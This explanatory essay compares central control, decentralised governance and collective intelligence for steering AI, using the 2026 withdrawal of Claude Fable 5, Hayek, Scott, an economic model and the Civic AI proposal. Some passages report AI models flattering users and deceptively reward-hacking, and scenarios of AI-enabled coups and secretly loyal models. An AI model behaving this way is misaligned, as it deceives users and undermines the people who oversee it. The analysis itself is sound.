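# Collective intelligence and decentralised governance as alternatives to central control of powerful technology

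## What do centralised optimisation, decentralised governance and collective intelligence mean?

Collective intelligence and decentralised governance are two families of proposals for steering powerful technology. Both are offered as alternatives to central control, under which a single government, company or computer system chooses for everyone. Decentralised governance spreads rule-making over several bodies. Collective intelligence methods gather the judgements of many people and combine them into a decision. Much of the current argument concerns artificial intelligence, where any of these arrangements could be used to decide whether to release a new model.

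In June 2026 a letter from a single US government department decided whether people all over the world could use two new AI models. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released Claude Fable 5 and a restricted sibling, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of what came before the order. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,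 to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to the company said that it had no earlier warning of a security threat and got 90 minutes to comply.

If many independent bodies made the decisions, no single letter could do that. Anthropic would decide whether to offer the model, each cloud company whether to carry it, each bank or hospital whether to let its staff use it, and each national government what to allow on its own territory. A bad decision by any one of them would affect fewer people. But a cautious government could not protect its public from an attack launched with the same model from a country where it was still on sale.

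A method that pools judgements would begin by putting the question to a large or representative group. For example, the Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, listed among its first projects a citizens' assembly on when and how to deploy language models. A *citizens' assembly* is a group chosen by lottery to mirror a population, whose members learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Somebody still has to hold the power to act on the recommendations. That could be one ministry or fifty companies, so pooling judgements is compatible with both central control and decentralised governance.

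### The terms

*Centralised optimisation* means that one decision-maker or system chooses for everyone by pursuing a single goal or measure. Central control and the pursuit of a single measure often occur separately. The order against Fable 5 was central, but the officials behind it were responding to a security concern, not trying to maximise a particular measure. A market of profit-seeking firms has no central decision-maker, but the Collective Intelligence Project calls profit-maximising markets a "value-flattening optimizer" because they reduce many values to one. In *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, Divya Siddarth, a co-founder of the project, argued that we will "never determine the one utility function for humanity" (a utility function is a formula that gives every outcome a score). She was objecting to the single measure more than to the single decision-maker, and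 she pointed to legal codes, contracts, elections and markets as plural ways of working through disagreements about values. An argument against using a single measure may not weaken the case for having a single decision-maker.

*Decentralised governance* is rule-making spread over several bodies, each able to decide some matters without permission from a centre. A *decision right* is the authority to settle a given question. *Polycentric governance* also requires many overlapping centres of authority, at several scales, to adjust to one another under some shared rules. Six AI companies that each write a safety policy and ignore the other five are decentralised. To be polycentric, they would need at least other authorities with a say over parts of the same problem and some common rules about whose decision counts where.

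Supporters of decentralisation often appeal to *local knowledge*, which is what people know about their own circumstances but find hard to write down or pass on. They also appeal to *exit*, which is people's ability to hold the leaders of a group or provider to account by leaving. Critics point to *externalities*, the effects of a decision on people who had no part in it. Both the release of Fable 5 and its withdrawal had externalities, since victims of cyberattacks have no vote when a company decides to launch a product and a customer in Brazil had no vote in Washington when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

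Critics also doubt the *coordination capacity* of separate actors, meaning their ability to adopt and keep to a joint course of action, including restraint. Restraint by one actor is easier to find. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed a training run, but the delay becomes coordination only if its competitors hold back too.

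*Collective intelligence* is the capacity of a group to judge or solve problems together, and the methods built to increase that capacity. These methods include votes, prediction markets and *bridging*, which ranks statements by the support they get from people who usually disagree. The Collective Intelligence Project uses the term more broadly, to include markets, nation-state democracy, courts and standards bodies. That broader meaning would also cover a government ministry, so contrasting a ministry with collective intelligence makes little sense unless the term has its narrower meaning.

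*Frontier AI* refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### Access, authority and information

A call to "decentralise AI" may refer to access to the technology (who can use, copy or alter it), authority over it (who has the right to make decisions about it), or the information used in those decisions (whose knowledge and preferences reach the people who decide). Any one of these can be widely spread while the other two stay concentrated.

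President Trump's Super Intelligence Force combines broad consultation with narrow authority. Trump set up the task force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its recommendations then go to the president. A regulator could likewise consult millions of people and still make every decision itself. For a slower and deeper form of consultation, Siddarth cites David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, about an algorithm that matches donated kidneys to patients. Independent experts, outside auditors and deliberative panels all had input. The process took ten years, and she doubts that it would work for everything.

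Open-weight models are widely accessible, but there may be no authority over them at all. *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, published by Asianet Newsable, reports an interview in which Clayton said that once such models are out in the "digital atmosphere", they can be used for good or "nefarious" purposes. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because customers reached it through services that the company and its cloud partners ran, but nobody can do that to a model file on a stranger's computer. Laws may still apply to the person who runs the file, but wide availability does not by itself create a central or local body to govern its use.

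An inspector can also have information about a technology without the authority to stop its use. Within eight days of each other in mid-2026, OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and Anthropic published plans for overseeing frontier AI. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment, whereas Anthropic proposed a regime resembling the US Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) rightly treats this as a sharp difference, since the evaluators would differ in authority even if they knew exactly the same things about a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes the blocking power, also warns against overly broad or heavy-handed regulation.

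Keeping the three apart matters when interpreting evidence. An experiment in which a crowd estimates a quantity better than an expert is evidence about pooling information, and is not by itself a reason to let everyone download a model or let every town write its own AI law. Siddarth might object to separating them so cleanly, because she holds that power-sharing has to reach the technology's architecture, its governance and the wider social institutions around it, and that collective procedures in the institutions alone are not enough. She may well be right that some combinations do not last. For example, a company can consult a panel for years and then drop its advice when following it becomes expensive. But that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

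In late 2026 the main decisions about frontier AI are made by a handful of companies and, in the United States, by a White House whose influence exceeds its formal powers. The companies decide what to train and, for the most part, when to release it. A June executive order created a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release, with no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The standards for that review are confidential, and neither side has to publish the results (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). But that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and approved access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). By July two unnamed sources had told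 CNBC that officials now dictated which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied in the same story that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

Since then the formal arrangements have stayed voluntary. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so authority over the checks remains with each firm. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).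 Clayton's task force has promised the wider public only a hearing. It has 120 days to recommend a system of oversight and is considering compulsory incident reports (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation that would go further and include limits on the pace of development.

### The transformative technology trilemma

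Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project with a 2022–23 whitepaper that sorts the politics of new technology by three goals. Progress means advancing what technology can do, participation means public input and self-determination, and safety means avoiding disproportionate risks. They call a technology "transformative" if it is likely to alter society significantly, and give birth control, air travel and the internet as examples. They think each rival camp assumes one goal must be sacrificed, and they name the failure that results.

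| Failure | Neglected goal | Examples in the whitepaper | Advantages it grants | Faults it finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalist acceleration | Safety | Venture-funded AI and biotech start-ups; private geoengineering | Decentralised decisions; investment in advances such as gene editing | Growing risks; little public oversight |
| Authoritarian technocracy | Participation | Global surveillance against catastrophic risk; China's response to Covid | Attention to risk; possibly easier coordination in a pandemic | Illegitimacy; the failures of central planning; the injustice of autocracy |
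| Shared stagnation | Progress | Antitrust and regulation; calls to stop investing in technology | Shared power; protection of privacy; distribution of wealth | Too little investment in, for example, nuclear power and medicines; neglect of large-scale coordination |

A trilemma usually means that nobody can have all three goals at once, but the founders make the weaker claim that the camps assume this trade-off. They propose a fourth path to all three goals, through research into better ways of finding out what people value and into new kinds of institution for acting on it, such as companies that cap their investors' returns.

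Siddarth and colleagues call the trilemma a "conceptual framework". Their whitepaper illustrates each corner with examples, but it does not measure the three goals or test whether more of one means less of another. They also concede that many of the mechanisms they favour lack data on how well they work in different settings.

The name "authoritarian technocracy" is also unfair to the more moderate case for central control. An elected government that could block a dangerous model after testing it, as Anthropic proposes, would concentrate authority without mass surveillance or autocracy. Such a government has no clear place in the whitepaper's scheme. Real actors also don't stay in one corner. In June 2026 the same administration first left the pace of releases to the companies, under its voluntary review, and then pulled Fable 5 from the market on security grounds without asking the public.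 The scheme is more useful for asking what a particular decision neglects than for classifying governments.

### Four tests of a wise decision

Comparing these arrangements requires a standard for a good decision. The four tests below are this reference's own, and others might choose or weigh them differently.

- Accuracy: does the decision rest on true beliefs about the facts and the likely consequences?
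- Fit: does it match what the people it affects value?
- Avoidance of irreversible harm: does it steer clear of losses that no later decision could repair?
- Ability to correct mistakes: will somebody notice an error, and can they undo it in time?

Researchers can often check accuracy afterwards against a correct answer, but fit has no such answer, so a method's success at estimating facts doesn't show that it can handle conflicts of value. The last two tests overlap but can conflict. If twenty bodies must all consent before a release, a rash launch is less likely, but if the same rule covers repairs, a bad policy is harder to change.

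The evidence on the order against Fable 5 is mixed. The order did well on irreversible harm, because customers lost a product for less than three weeks, whereas the damage from a serious cyberattack might have been permanent. If the order was a mistake, it was correctable. The government lifted it after Anthropic added a filter that, by the company's own account, stops the reported technique in more than 99% of test cases. There is little evidence on fit, because the published accounts describe calls between executives and officials but no attempt to ask users or the likely victims of an attack. Accuracy is the hardest to judge. The Tech Portal reported Anthropic's claim that, in its tests, other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little of the danger. But Anthropic had an interest in saying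 this, and outsiders have little to check it against. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

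## Why might a central decision-maker steer badly, and does AI change that?

The officials who took Fable 5 off the market had days to judge, from Washington, how dangerous it was, which depended on what attackers around the world could already do without it. Critics of central control expect such decisions to go wrong for three main reasons. The central decision-maker may know too little about the circumstances it governs, pursue a measure that no longer matches what people want, or use its position to make itself impossible to remove. AI greatly weakens the argument about knowledge, but it does little to answer the arguments about goals and power and may strengthen them.

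### Knowledge that does not reach the centre

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek answered that no board could have that information, because it never exists in one place.

Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns the particular circumstances of time and place, though he granted that a well-chosen body of experts may hold the best scientific knowledge. A shipper knows which tramp steamers are sailing half-empty, and a manager knows of a machine that isn't fully used. Somebody has to turn this knowledge into statistics to send it to a central board, and statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that the decision may depend on. The facts also change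 from day to day. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot doesn't know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek's solution was the price system. If a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. So his case for decentralisation depends on both local decisions and a signal that connects them.

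For many decisions about AI, no such signal exists. A company about to release a model knows the price of computing power, but no price reflects the risk the release adds for hospitals and power stations. Local knowledge also matters less for some of these decisions than for others. Whether a model can write a working cyberattack is the sort of technical question Hayek thought experts could answer, unlike the question of how one hospital's staff would use the model.

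The political scientist James C. Scott made a similar argument from history in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of the book by the economist Bradford DeLong (1999), retells its opening case, German forestry. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters planted large forests of a single species, Norway spruce or Scotch pine. The owners grew richer for about a century. But the foresters had cleared the underbrush so that lumberjacks could move about, and many of the insects, birds and mammals disappeared as a result. Without the animals and the rotting wood, the soil's nutrients were not replaced. Trees of the same age and species knocked one another over in storms, and pests that attacked that species spread rapidly. In the end the forests were poor even at producing timber.

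The case also adds to Hayek's argument. In *Letters to the Editor*, the political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) points out that Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by reshaping society to make it easier to know, and that they often learn much of what they need for administrative purposes. A centre that lacks local knowledge can therefore try to collect it, or it can make the world so uniform that the knowledge matters less. The German foresters did the latter by growing forests of identical trees, which are easy to count, and the damage took about a century to show.

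DeLong agrees with Scott about planned societies. His main complaint is that Scott barely acknowledges Hayek, who had made the same points decades earlier. But he also asks why Scott began with German forestry rather than English farming a century or so before, where systematic experiments had worked out how to rotate crops and feed the soil so that yields lasted. That question exposes a weakness in Scott's evidence. Because he chose cases of failure, his book explains well how central plans go wrong but doesn't show how often they do.

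Scott was also less fond of markets than Hayek was, because he thought large-scale capitalism imposes uniformity too. On that view, a company that serves one AI model to people in every country should worry us for some of the same reasons as a planning ministry.

### A model of when headquarters should decide

Hayek treated the dispersal of knowledge as fixed. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model what would happen to his conclusion if that dispersal could change.

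The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a cafe in a chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafes. Each then decides how much effort to put in, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, and each party bears the burden of its own. Finally, they produce something together and divide the proceeds.

Ownership matters because it determines what each party could earn if the others walked away. A manager who owns her cafe and its ovens can carry on alone, so she keeps some of the return on her effort however the bargaining goes. If headquarters owns the ovens, she lacks that fallback and has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood.

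Two numbers decide which arrangement does better:

- The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is how many times more an extra unit of a manager's effort produces when headquarters directs both cafes together than when it works with hers alone. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
- *Local autonomy*, α, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the value of that extra effort that the manager could get without headquarters.

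A centre helps with coordination partly because it needs fewer connections. Ten managers who all deal with one another need ninety one-way links, but only ten links to a hub. The hub can also enforce agreements by threatening to cut anyone who breaks them off from the whole network.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Three parties can arrive in six orders. In three of them, the manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. In one, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other two, she arrives last. Her incentive to invest is therefore a weighted sum over these three cases, with weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

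The 1/3 term is the same whoever owns the cafes, so it drops out of the comparison. If headquarters owns both, the manager produces nothing alone, but λ multiplies her 1/6 term. If she owns her own cafe, the 1/6 term is unchanged and she gains a fallback worth α/2. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns everything, so central control produces more in total whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

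If α is 0.3, a manager's extra effort would have to be worth more than 1.9 times as much under joint direction for the condition to hold. If managers can achieve nothing alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough. If they can get the full value of their effort without headquarters (α = 1), the threshold rises to 4 times.

Hayek's argument applies when each cafe depends on know-how that its manager cannot pass on. Headquarters can buy both sets of ovens, but each set is useless without its own manager, so owning both gives headquarters nothing extra to work with when only one manager cooperates. Headquarters therefore has the same incentives under central or local ownership, while each manager has stronger incentives if she owns her cafe. Local control is therefore better in the model, however large λ is.

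Even if knowledge can travel, headquarters may not be able to take it all in. Suppose that there are N managers and that headquarters can process information about only K of their units. The gains from coordination then appear only in those K units, and the condition for control by the centre becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

With α still at 0.3, this gives:

| Managers (N) | Units the centre can process (K) | λ must exceed |
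| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 13.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.37 |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The centre does better above the threshold, but it may also do better below it, for instance if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'. A λ of 1.5 in the two-cafe case would therefore not prove that local control is best.

The model helps show which quantities matter, but its thresholds are not based on measurements of λ or α, and it compares only two extremes, in which headquarters owns as much as it can or nothing at all. When headquarters can process only five units out of ten, it still owns all ten, and it gains nothing from working with the managers of the five it neglects. It could instead own five and leave the other five alone, but the model excludes such mixtures, which account for much of the appeal of polycentric governance.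 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that using the same λ however many units the centre coordinates is a strong assumption.

### How AI weakens Hayek's argument

In the model Hayek relies on two obstacles, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI lowers both.

One assumption behind Hayek's result is that knowledge stays with the person who has it. Software now turns paper archives into searchable records. Machine-learning systems learn the habits of skilled workers from transcripts of their work, including habits the workers couldn't have explained. They also find patterns that no one on the spot knew, for example in payment fraud. Some of Hayek's examples look dated as a result. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream or which lorry was half-empty, but Walmart's head office can now get much of this from detailed checkout data.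 Once know-how can be transferred along with equipment, Hayek's result no longer applies, and the question is again whether λ exceeds the threshold.

The other obstacle is limited attention. By 2025 AI models could take in hundreds of pages at once, and search tools let them fetch relevant facts from far larger stores. Both raise K in the formal model. For ten managers, raising K from 5 to 10 halves the λ needed to guarantee a win for the centre, so a λ of 2 goes from too low to more than enough.

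The Cosmos Institute, which promotes decentralised AI, argues in *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* that no central authority, human or AI, could ever gather our most valuable knowledge, however good machines become. It describes this knowledge as embodied in people's habits, such as a diplomat's ability to read a room. Given the examples above, I don't think we can rule this out forever, and most of what Hayek listed was not this kind of knowledge. An idle machine, for example, is a plain fact that nobody had reported in time, and a sensor can report it.

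The essay's better argument is that competition creates knowledge. Until ten firms have tried ten approaches, there are no results to send to headquarters, however good its software. A central decision-maker can run its own trials, but the Cosmos Institute expects it to run fewer and to judge them by what its leaders can see and value. That seems plausible to me, though the essay offers no measurements.

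Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list limits of their own. Systems that learn from past data do well on common cases but can fail on rare ones. Radiologists still had an advantage on unusual diagnoses, where errors are most dangerous. People's preferences are a kind of knowledge too, and the more idiosyncratic they are, the worse machines predict them. Delay also matters, because a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth, and trading systems and military drones may have only milliseconds to respond. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods. The law can keep decisions separate even where combining them would be worthwhile, through merger control, privacy rules that block large pools of data, or licences that require a human pilot or doctor.

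Hitzig and Brynjolfsson reply to most of this that the exceptions will cover a smaller and smaller share of the economy. But they wrote *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) for a volume on *transformative* AI, by which they mean systems able to do all the cognitive work that humans can do. In their workshop slides for the chapter, they answer the objection about rare cases by saying that it "fights the premise of the workshop". That is fair as a matter of scope, but it means the model gives anyone who doubts the premise no reason to expect the exceptions to shrink.

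AI could also make headquarters' knowledge easy to copy, so that local managers could use it without giving up control. The slides include this possibility as a "maybe" and cite evidence that single AI agents outperform complicated teams of agents. Such tests compare ways of completing a task, so they are weak evidence about who should own a cafe or regulate a hospital.

The evidence from retailing predates the AI in question. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. Across American retailing, single-shop firms' share of sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to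 about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

Mrs. Fields and Walmart are direct evidence that information technology can move decisions to the centre. The industry figures are weaker evidence, because a large chain can still leave choices to its shop managers, and chains may grow for other reasons, such as buying more cheaply. None of the figures shows that the central decisions were better. One example in the slides seems to show decisions moving away from the centre. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson count start-ups built around AI as centralised, but they quote a co-founder of the software company Gamma describing an employee who built his own analytics system so that he didn't have to ask a data team.

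### A measure that stops measuring

A central decision-maker with perfect information would still need to know what to aim for. The German foresters managed their land for saleable timber, which was a reasonable sign of a good forest at first but stopped being one once they became very good at producing it.

A measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a forester has ten units of effort to divide between growing timber and looking after the soil, and the forest's long-run worth is the product of the two. The owner rewards only timber. When the forester goes from two units on timber to five, the forest's worth rises with the timber measure, from 16 (2 × 8) to 25 (5 × 5). At eight units the worth is back to 16, and at ten it is zero, even though the timber measure is at its highest. A half-hearted forester might stop at five and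 never discover the flaw, but a tireless one will go to ten.

More capable AI would pursue a central decision-maker's target more tirelessly, even when the target is a poor measure of what people need. In *The New AI Policy Frontier* (2025), Anton Leicht cites a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it made the model flatter users. He also cites two other models, Sonnet 3.7 and o3, that engaged in deceptive "reward-hacking", scoring well without doing what their designers wanted. These models are older and the harms were small, but the problem arose even though the developers had strong commercial reasons to avoid it.

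Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues made a related charge against the AI industry as a whole in *How AI Fails Us* (2021). They argued that the dominant vision of AI optimises for artificial measures of how well machines replicate people, when it should aim to help people work together, and that it concentrates decisions in an engineering elite. They called this vision unproductive and dangerous. The systems built since then have been useful, which counts against "unproductive" but not against the complaint that a small group chose the target.

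AI could help a central government by letting it watch hundreds of measures at once and read what citizens write in their own words, which would have helped the foresters. But the government would still have to decide how much of one good thing to give up for another. Till data show what people buy, but they can't settle how a town should weigh new jobs against a cleaner river. Hayek saw this difficulty too, and described the economic problem as serving ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model cannot resolve it, because the model starts from a surplus that all the parties want to increase.

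Spreading out decisions does not solve the problem by itself. A thousand forest owners who sell to the same timber market may all plant the same spruce. Separate decision-makers offer protection if they use different measures of success, or if one can see that a neighbour's forest is healthier and copy the neighbour's methods.

### A centre that nobody can remove

Even if the centre has the facts and currently pursues a goal that most people share, something has to stop it from changing the goal later. Scott's account of Soviet collective farms, which DeLong quotes, shows how far a ruler's idea of success can differ from everyone else's. The farms were bad at producing food, but from Stalin's point of view they worked, because they let the state decide what to plant, fix rural wages, take much of the grain and break the countryside as a political force.

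Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, explained in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi why AI could make such control easier. Staging a coup, invading a country or running a company like Amazon currently takes the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. If AI systems could do the work, a small group could carry out projects that most people would find abhorrent. The group could also turn money into labour almost at once by paying for more copies of the AI systems.

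Hadshar describes three ways in which power could become extremely concentrated. A group may seize it deliberately, for example in a military coup that relies on AI. Most people may lose their economic leverage because nobody needs their work. Or people may no longer understand events well enough to notice what is happening. She expects some mixture of the three. In her scenario for the United States, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Voters without jobs back whoever promises the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

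Qureshi objected that earlier tyrannies have all fallen. Hadshar replied that those tyrannies had rivals. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost out to competitors. A single global power would have no rivals. Even if there were several powers, they might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the spoils, although she isn't sure this will be technically possible.

Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion through economics. He argues that throughout history the owners of capital have depended on workers and soldiers. Once machines can replace both, elites lose their reason to support public education and have no incentive to pay for a basic income. He also expects the leading AI companies to gain political power, because they could threaten to cut off a whole country. Only this second argument depends on how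 hard it is for competitors to catch up.

Both writers acknowledge that they are reasoning about a future with no close precedent. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. Hadshar says that if AI had stopped improving in December 2025, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range. Their case depends on whether AI comes to replace most human labour. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case for central control is also strongest if that happens, so central control would be hardest to undo under the same conditions that would make it most efficient.

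Their model cannot show otherwise, because it assumes that the parties choose the owner together at the start and that headquarters never rewrites the deal. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss politics separately, warning that concentrated firms can lobby more effectively and may control what the public reads. They think the danger depends less on centralisation itself than on how people hold power to account.

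Safeguards can make matters worse by moving power from one place to another. Hadshar gives the example of audits that check whether a model is secretly loyal to somebody. These would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they would also stop a well-meaning company from adding a way to disable its systems if a government tried to seize power with them. Government oversight of the companies has the opposite drawback. She is therefore more hopeful about measures that strengthen several institutions at once, such as giving each branch of government access to the best AI systems. This kind of dispersal is still open to the objection that only a strong centre can prevent a catastrophe.

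### The economic pull towards the centre

Even if the arguments about goals and power are right, the economics of AI favour large organisations. In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak (2026) compares today's AI to the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which were big, expensive and associated with the military. The hobbyists who wanted to put computers in everyone's hands succeeded because the machines became small and cheap. AI is moving in the opposite direction, because the reliable way to build more capable systems is to use more computing power, data and electricity. The few organisations that can afford this may capture most of the value.

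Barak, who works on AI safety, thinks concentration of power could be the "default path" but denies that it is inevitable, because legislators and institutions can choose how to trade efficiency and safety against individual autonomy. He also distrusts safety as a reason to put one party in charge. He thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it in the McCarthy era or under the US National Security Agency surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, even though the Soviet spies and the terrorists were real. The comparison is a good warning about how governments use threats, but it applies to AI only if the worst harms from AI would be about as limited as those from spies and terrorists, which defenders of central control dispute.

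Leicht is sympathetic to decentralised proposals but more worried about their politics. Companies have strong reasons to build systems that work without people. In chess, teams of humans and computers outplayed computers alone for only a short time, and once humans slow a system down, employing them only adds cost. Selling complete AI "employees" also lets a company make it harder for customers to switch to a competitor. Reformers can't count on public support either, since many people may prefer a secure job or a transfer payment to a constant struggle to keep up with their AI assistant.

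Governments have their own reasons to resist decentralising AI. Leicht argues from history that they let a technology decentralise mostly when they fail to see its importance in time, as with the internet, and they have already noticed AI. The White House's control over access to new models in 2026 is consistent with this. Rivalry between states adds to the pressure, because a government that spreads out control risks being overtaken by rivals that centralise.

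Leicht recommends small experiments that show decentralised approaches working, alliances with parties and unions, and a separation between civilian AI and its military uses. The separation may be the hardest to achieve. He suspects that armies want the same abilities that make a system valuable to businesses, such as automating work and speeding up research.

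## What would small-scale governance built on relationships look like?

The small experiments that Leicht recommends could test Civic AI, one of the most detailed designs available. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have been developing it since 2025. They propose many limited AI systems instead of one general system for everybody. A single community, such as a school, a union or a neighbourhood, would own each system, inspect it and be able to switch it off.

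Tang and Green call such a system a *kami*, after the spirits in Japan's Shinto religion that belong to one river, grove or tree. A river's kami looks after the river and does not try to run the forest. *6-Pack of Care* (Green and Tang, 2025) explains that once a community has healed or moved on, its kami can go too, "with no regret". Software is not naturally limited in this way, so Civic AI relies on limits that people build in, such as caps on computing power and on how many people the system reaches, an end date, and a ban on new tasks without fresh consent from the community. The founders don't intend this approach to replace technical safeguards, which the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes as indispensable.

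### Six principles from the ethics of care

The proposal draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into phases. People notice a need, take responsibility for it and do the work, and the person who received the care shows whether it helped. Tronto adds a fifth phase, "caring with", in which people share these tasks as fellow citizens. Tang and Green turn each phase into a principle for AI and add a sixth principle, symbiosis.

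| Principle | Tronto's phase | Question for an AI system | Typical requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentiveness | Caring about | What do the people closest to the problem see that institutions miss? | Look for missing groups; let people correct summaries of what they said |
| Responsibility | Taking care of | Who must answer for it, and with what authority? | A public contract with a named owner |
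| Competence | Care-giving | Does it work in practice? | Trials before release; a record of the reasons for each decision |
| Responsiveness | Care-receiving | Can the people affected contest a result and force a repair? | Deadlines for appeals; tests written by the community |
| Solidarity | Caring with | Do the surrounding rules reward cooperation and let people leave? | Data that users can take to another supplier |
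| Symbiosis | (added) | Does it stay local and temporary? | Caps, an end date, rehearsed handovers |

Tang's argument for care ethics in Civic AI starts from the speed of AI systems. If a system pursues an outcome thousands of times faster than people can follow, nobody can step in before the side effects spread. If it follows rules instead, it can exploit the gap between their wording and their purpose faster than anyone can close it. Theories of care, however, have always dealt with unequal parties, such as a nurse and a patient.

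The contrast with rules and outcomes is overstated, because Civic AI's contracts are rules and contain numerical targets. A supplier could learn to hit those targets without helping anyone, much as the German foresters maximised timber. Civic AI recommends rotating a small set of measures, which makes such gaming harder but doesn't prevent it.

Tronto's account of how people avoid responsibility is more directly useful. She lists "passes" that excuse the powerful from caring for others, such as the claims that they already earn the money or that people in need should have bought help on the market. Civic AI extends the idea to companies that spread authority so widely that nobody has to answer for a decision. It therefore requires one named owner for each promise.

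### A home-care assistant from launch to retirement

Civic AI's main worked example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps flood victims claim emergency cash. A home-care provider, for example, might use the same rules to govern an assistant that drafts notes after each visit and answers care workers' questions.

Before launch, the provider asks clients, relatives and care workers what the assistant should and shouldn't do. They might let it draft notes but forbid managers to use it as a reason for cutting visits from two a day to one. Green has heard this worry from people in the sector. Their answers go into an *engagement contract*, ideally one page long, which covers the assistant's purpose and data, the provider's obligations, the conditions for pausing the assistant, and the remedies when something goes wrong. Managers who reject a recommendation must publish their reasons. A board of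 community members, care experts and lawyers can pause or veto major changes. A *participation officer* keeps track of the promises made, and the supplier's pay depends on keeping those promises.

The assistant first runs in *shadow mode*, where it proposes notes and answers but nobody acts on them. In the flood example, a new rule spends a week in this mode and then applies to 10% of the relevant claims. Staff withdraw it if the appeal rate passes 15%. An independent audit follows before general release, according to Civic AI.

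Clients and care workers write tests as well, and Green gives a real example of why they should. A person fell at home, and their helper asked an AI system how to get them up. It told the helper to call an ambulance, but none was available. An engineer would probably have passed that answer, but a care worker who had waited hours for an ambulance might have written a test that failed it.

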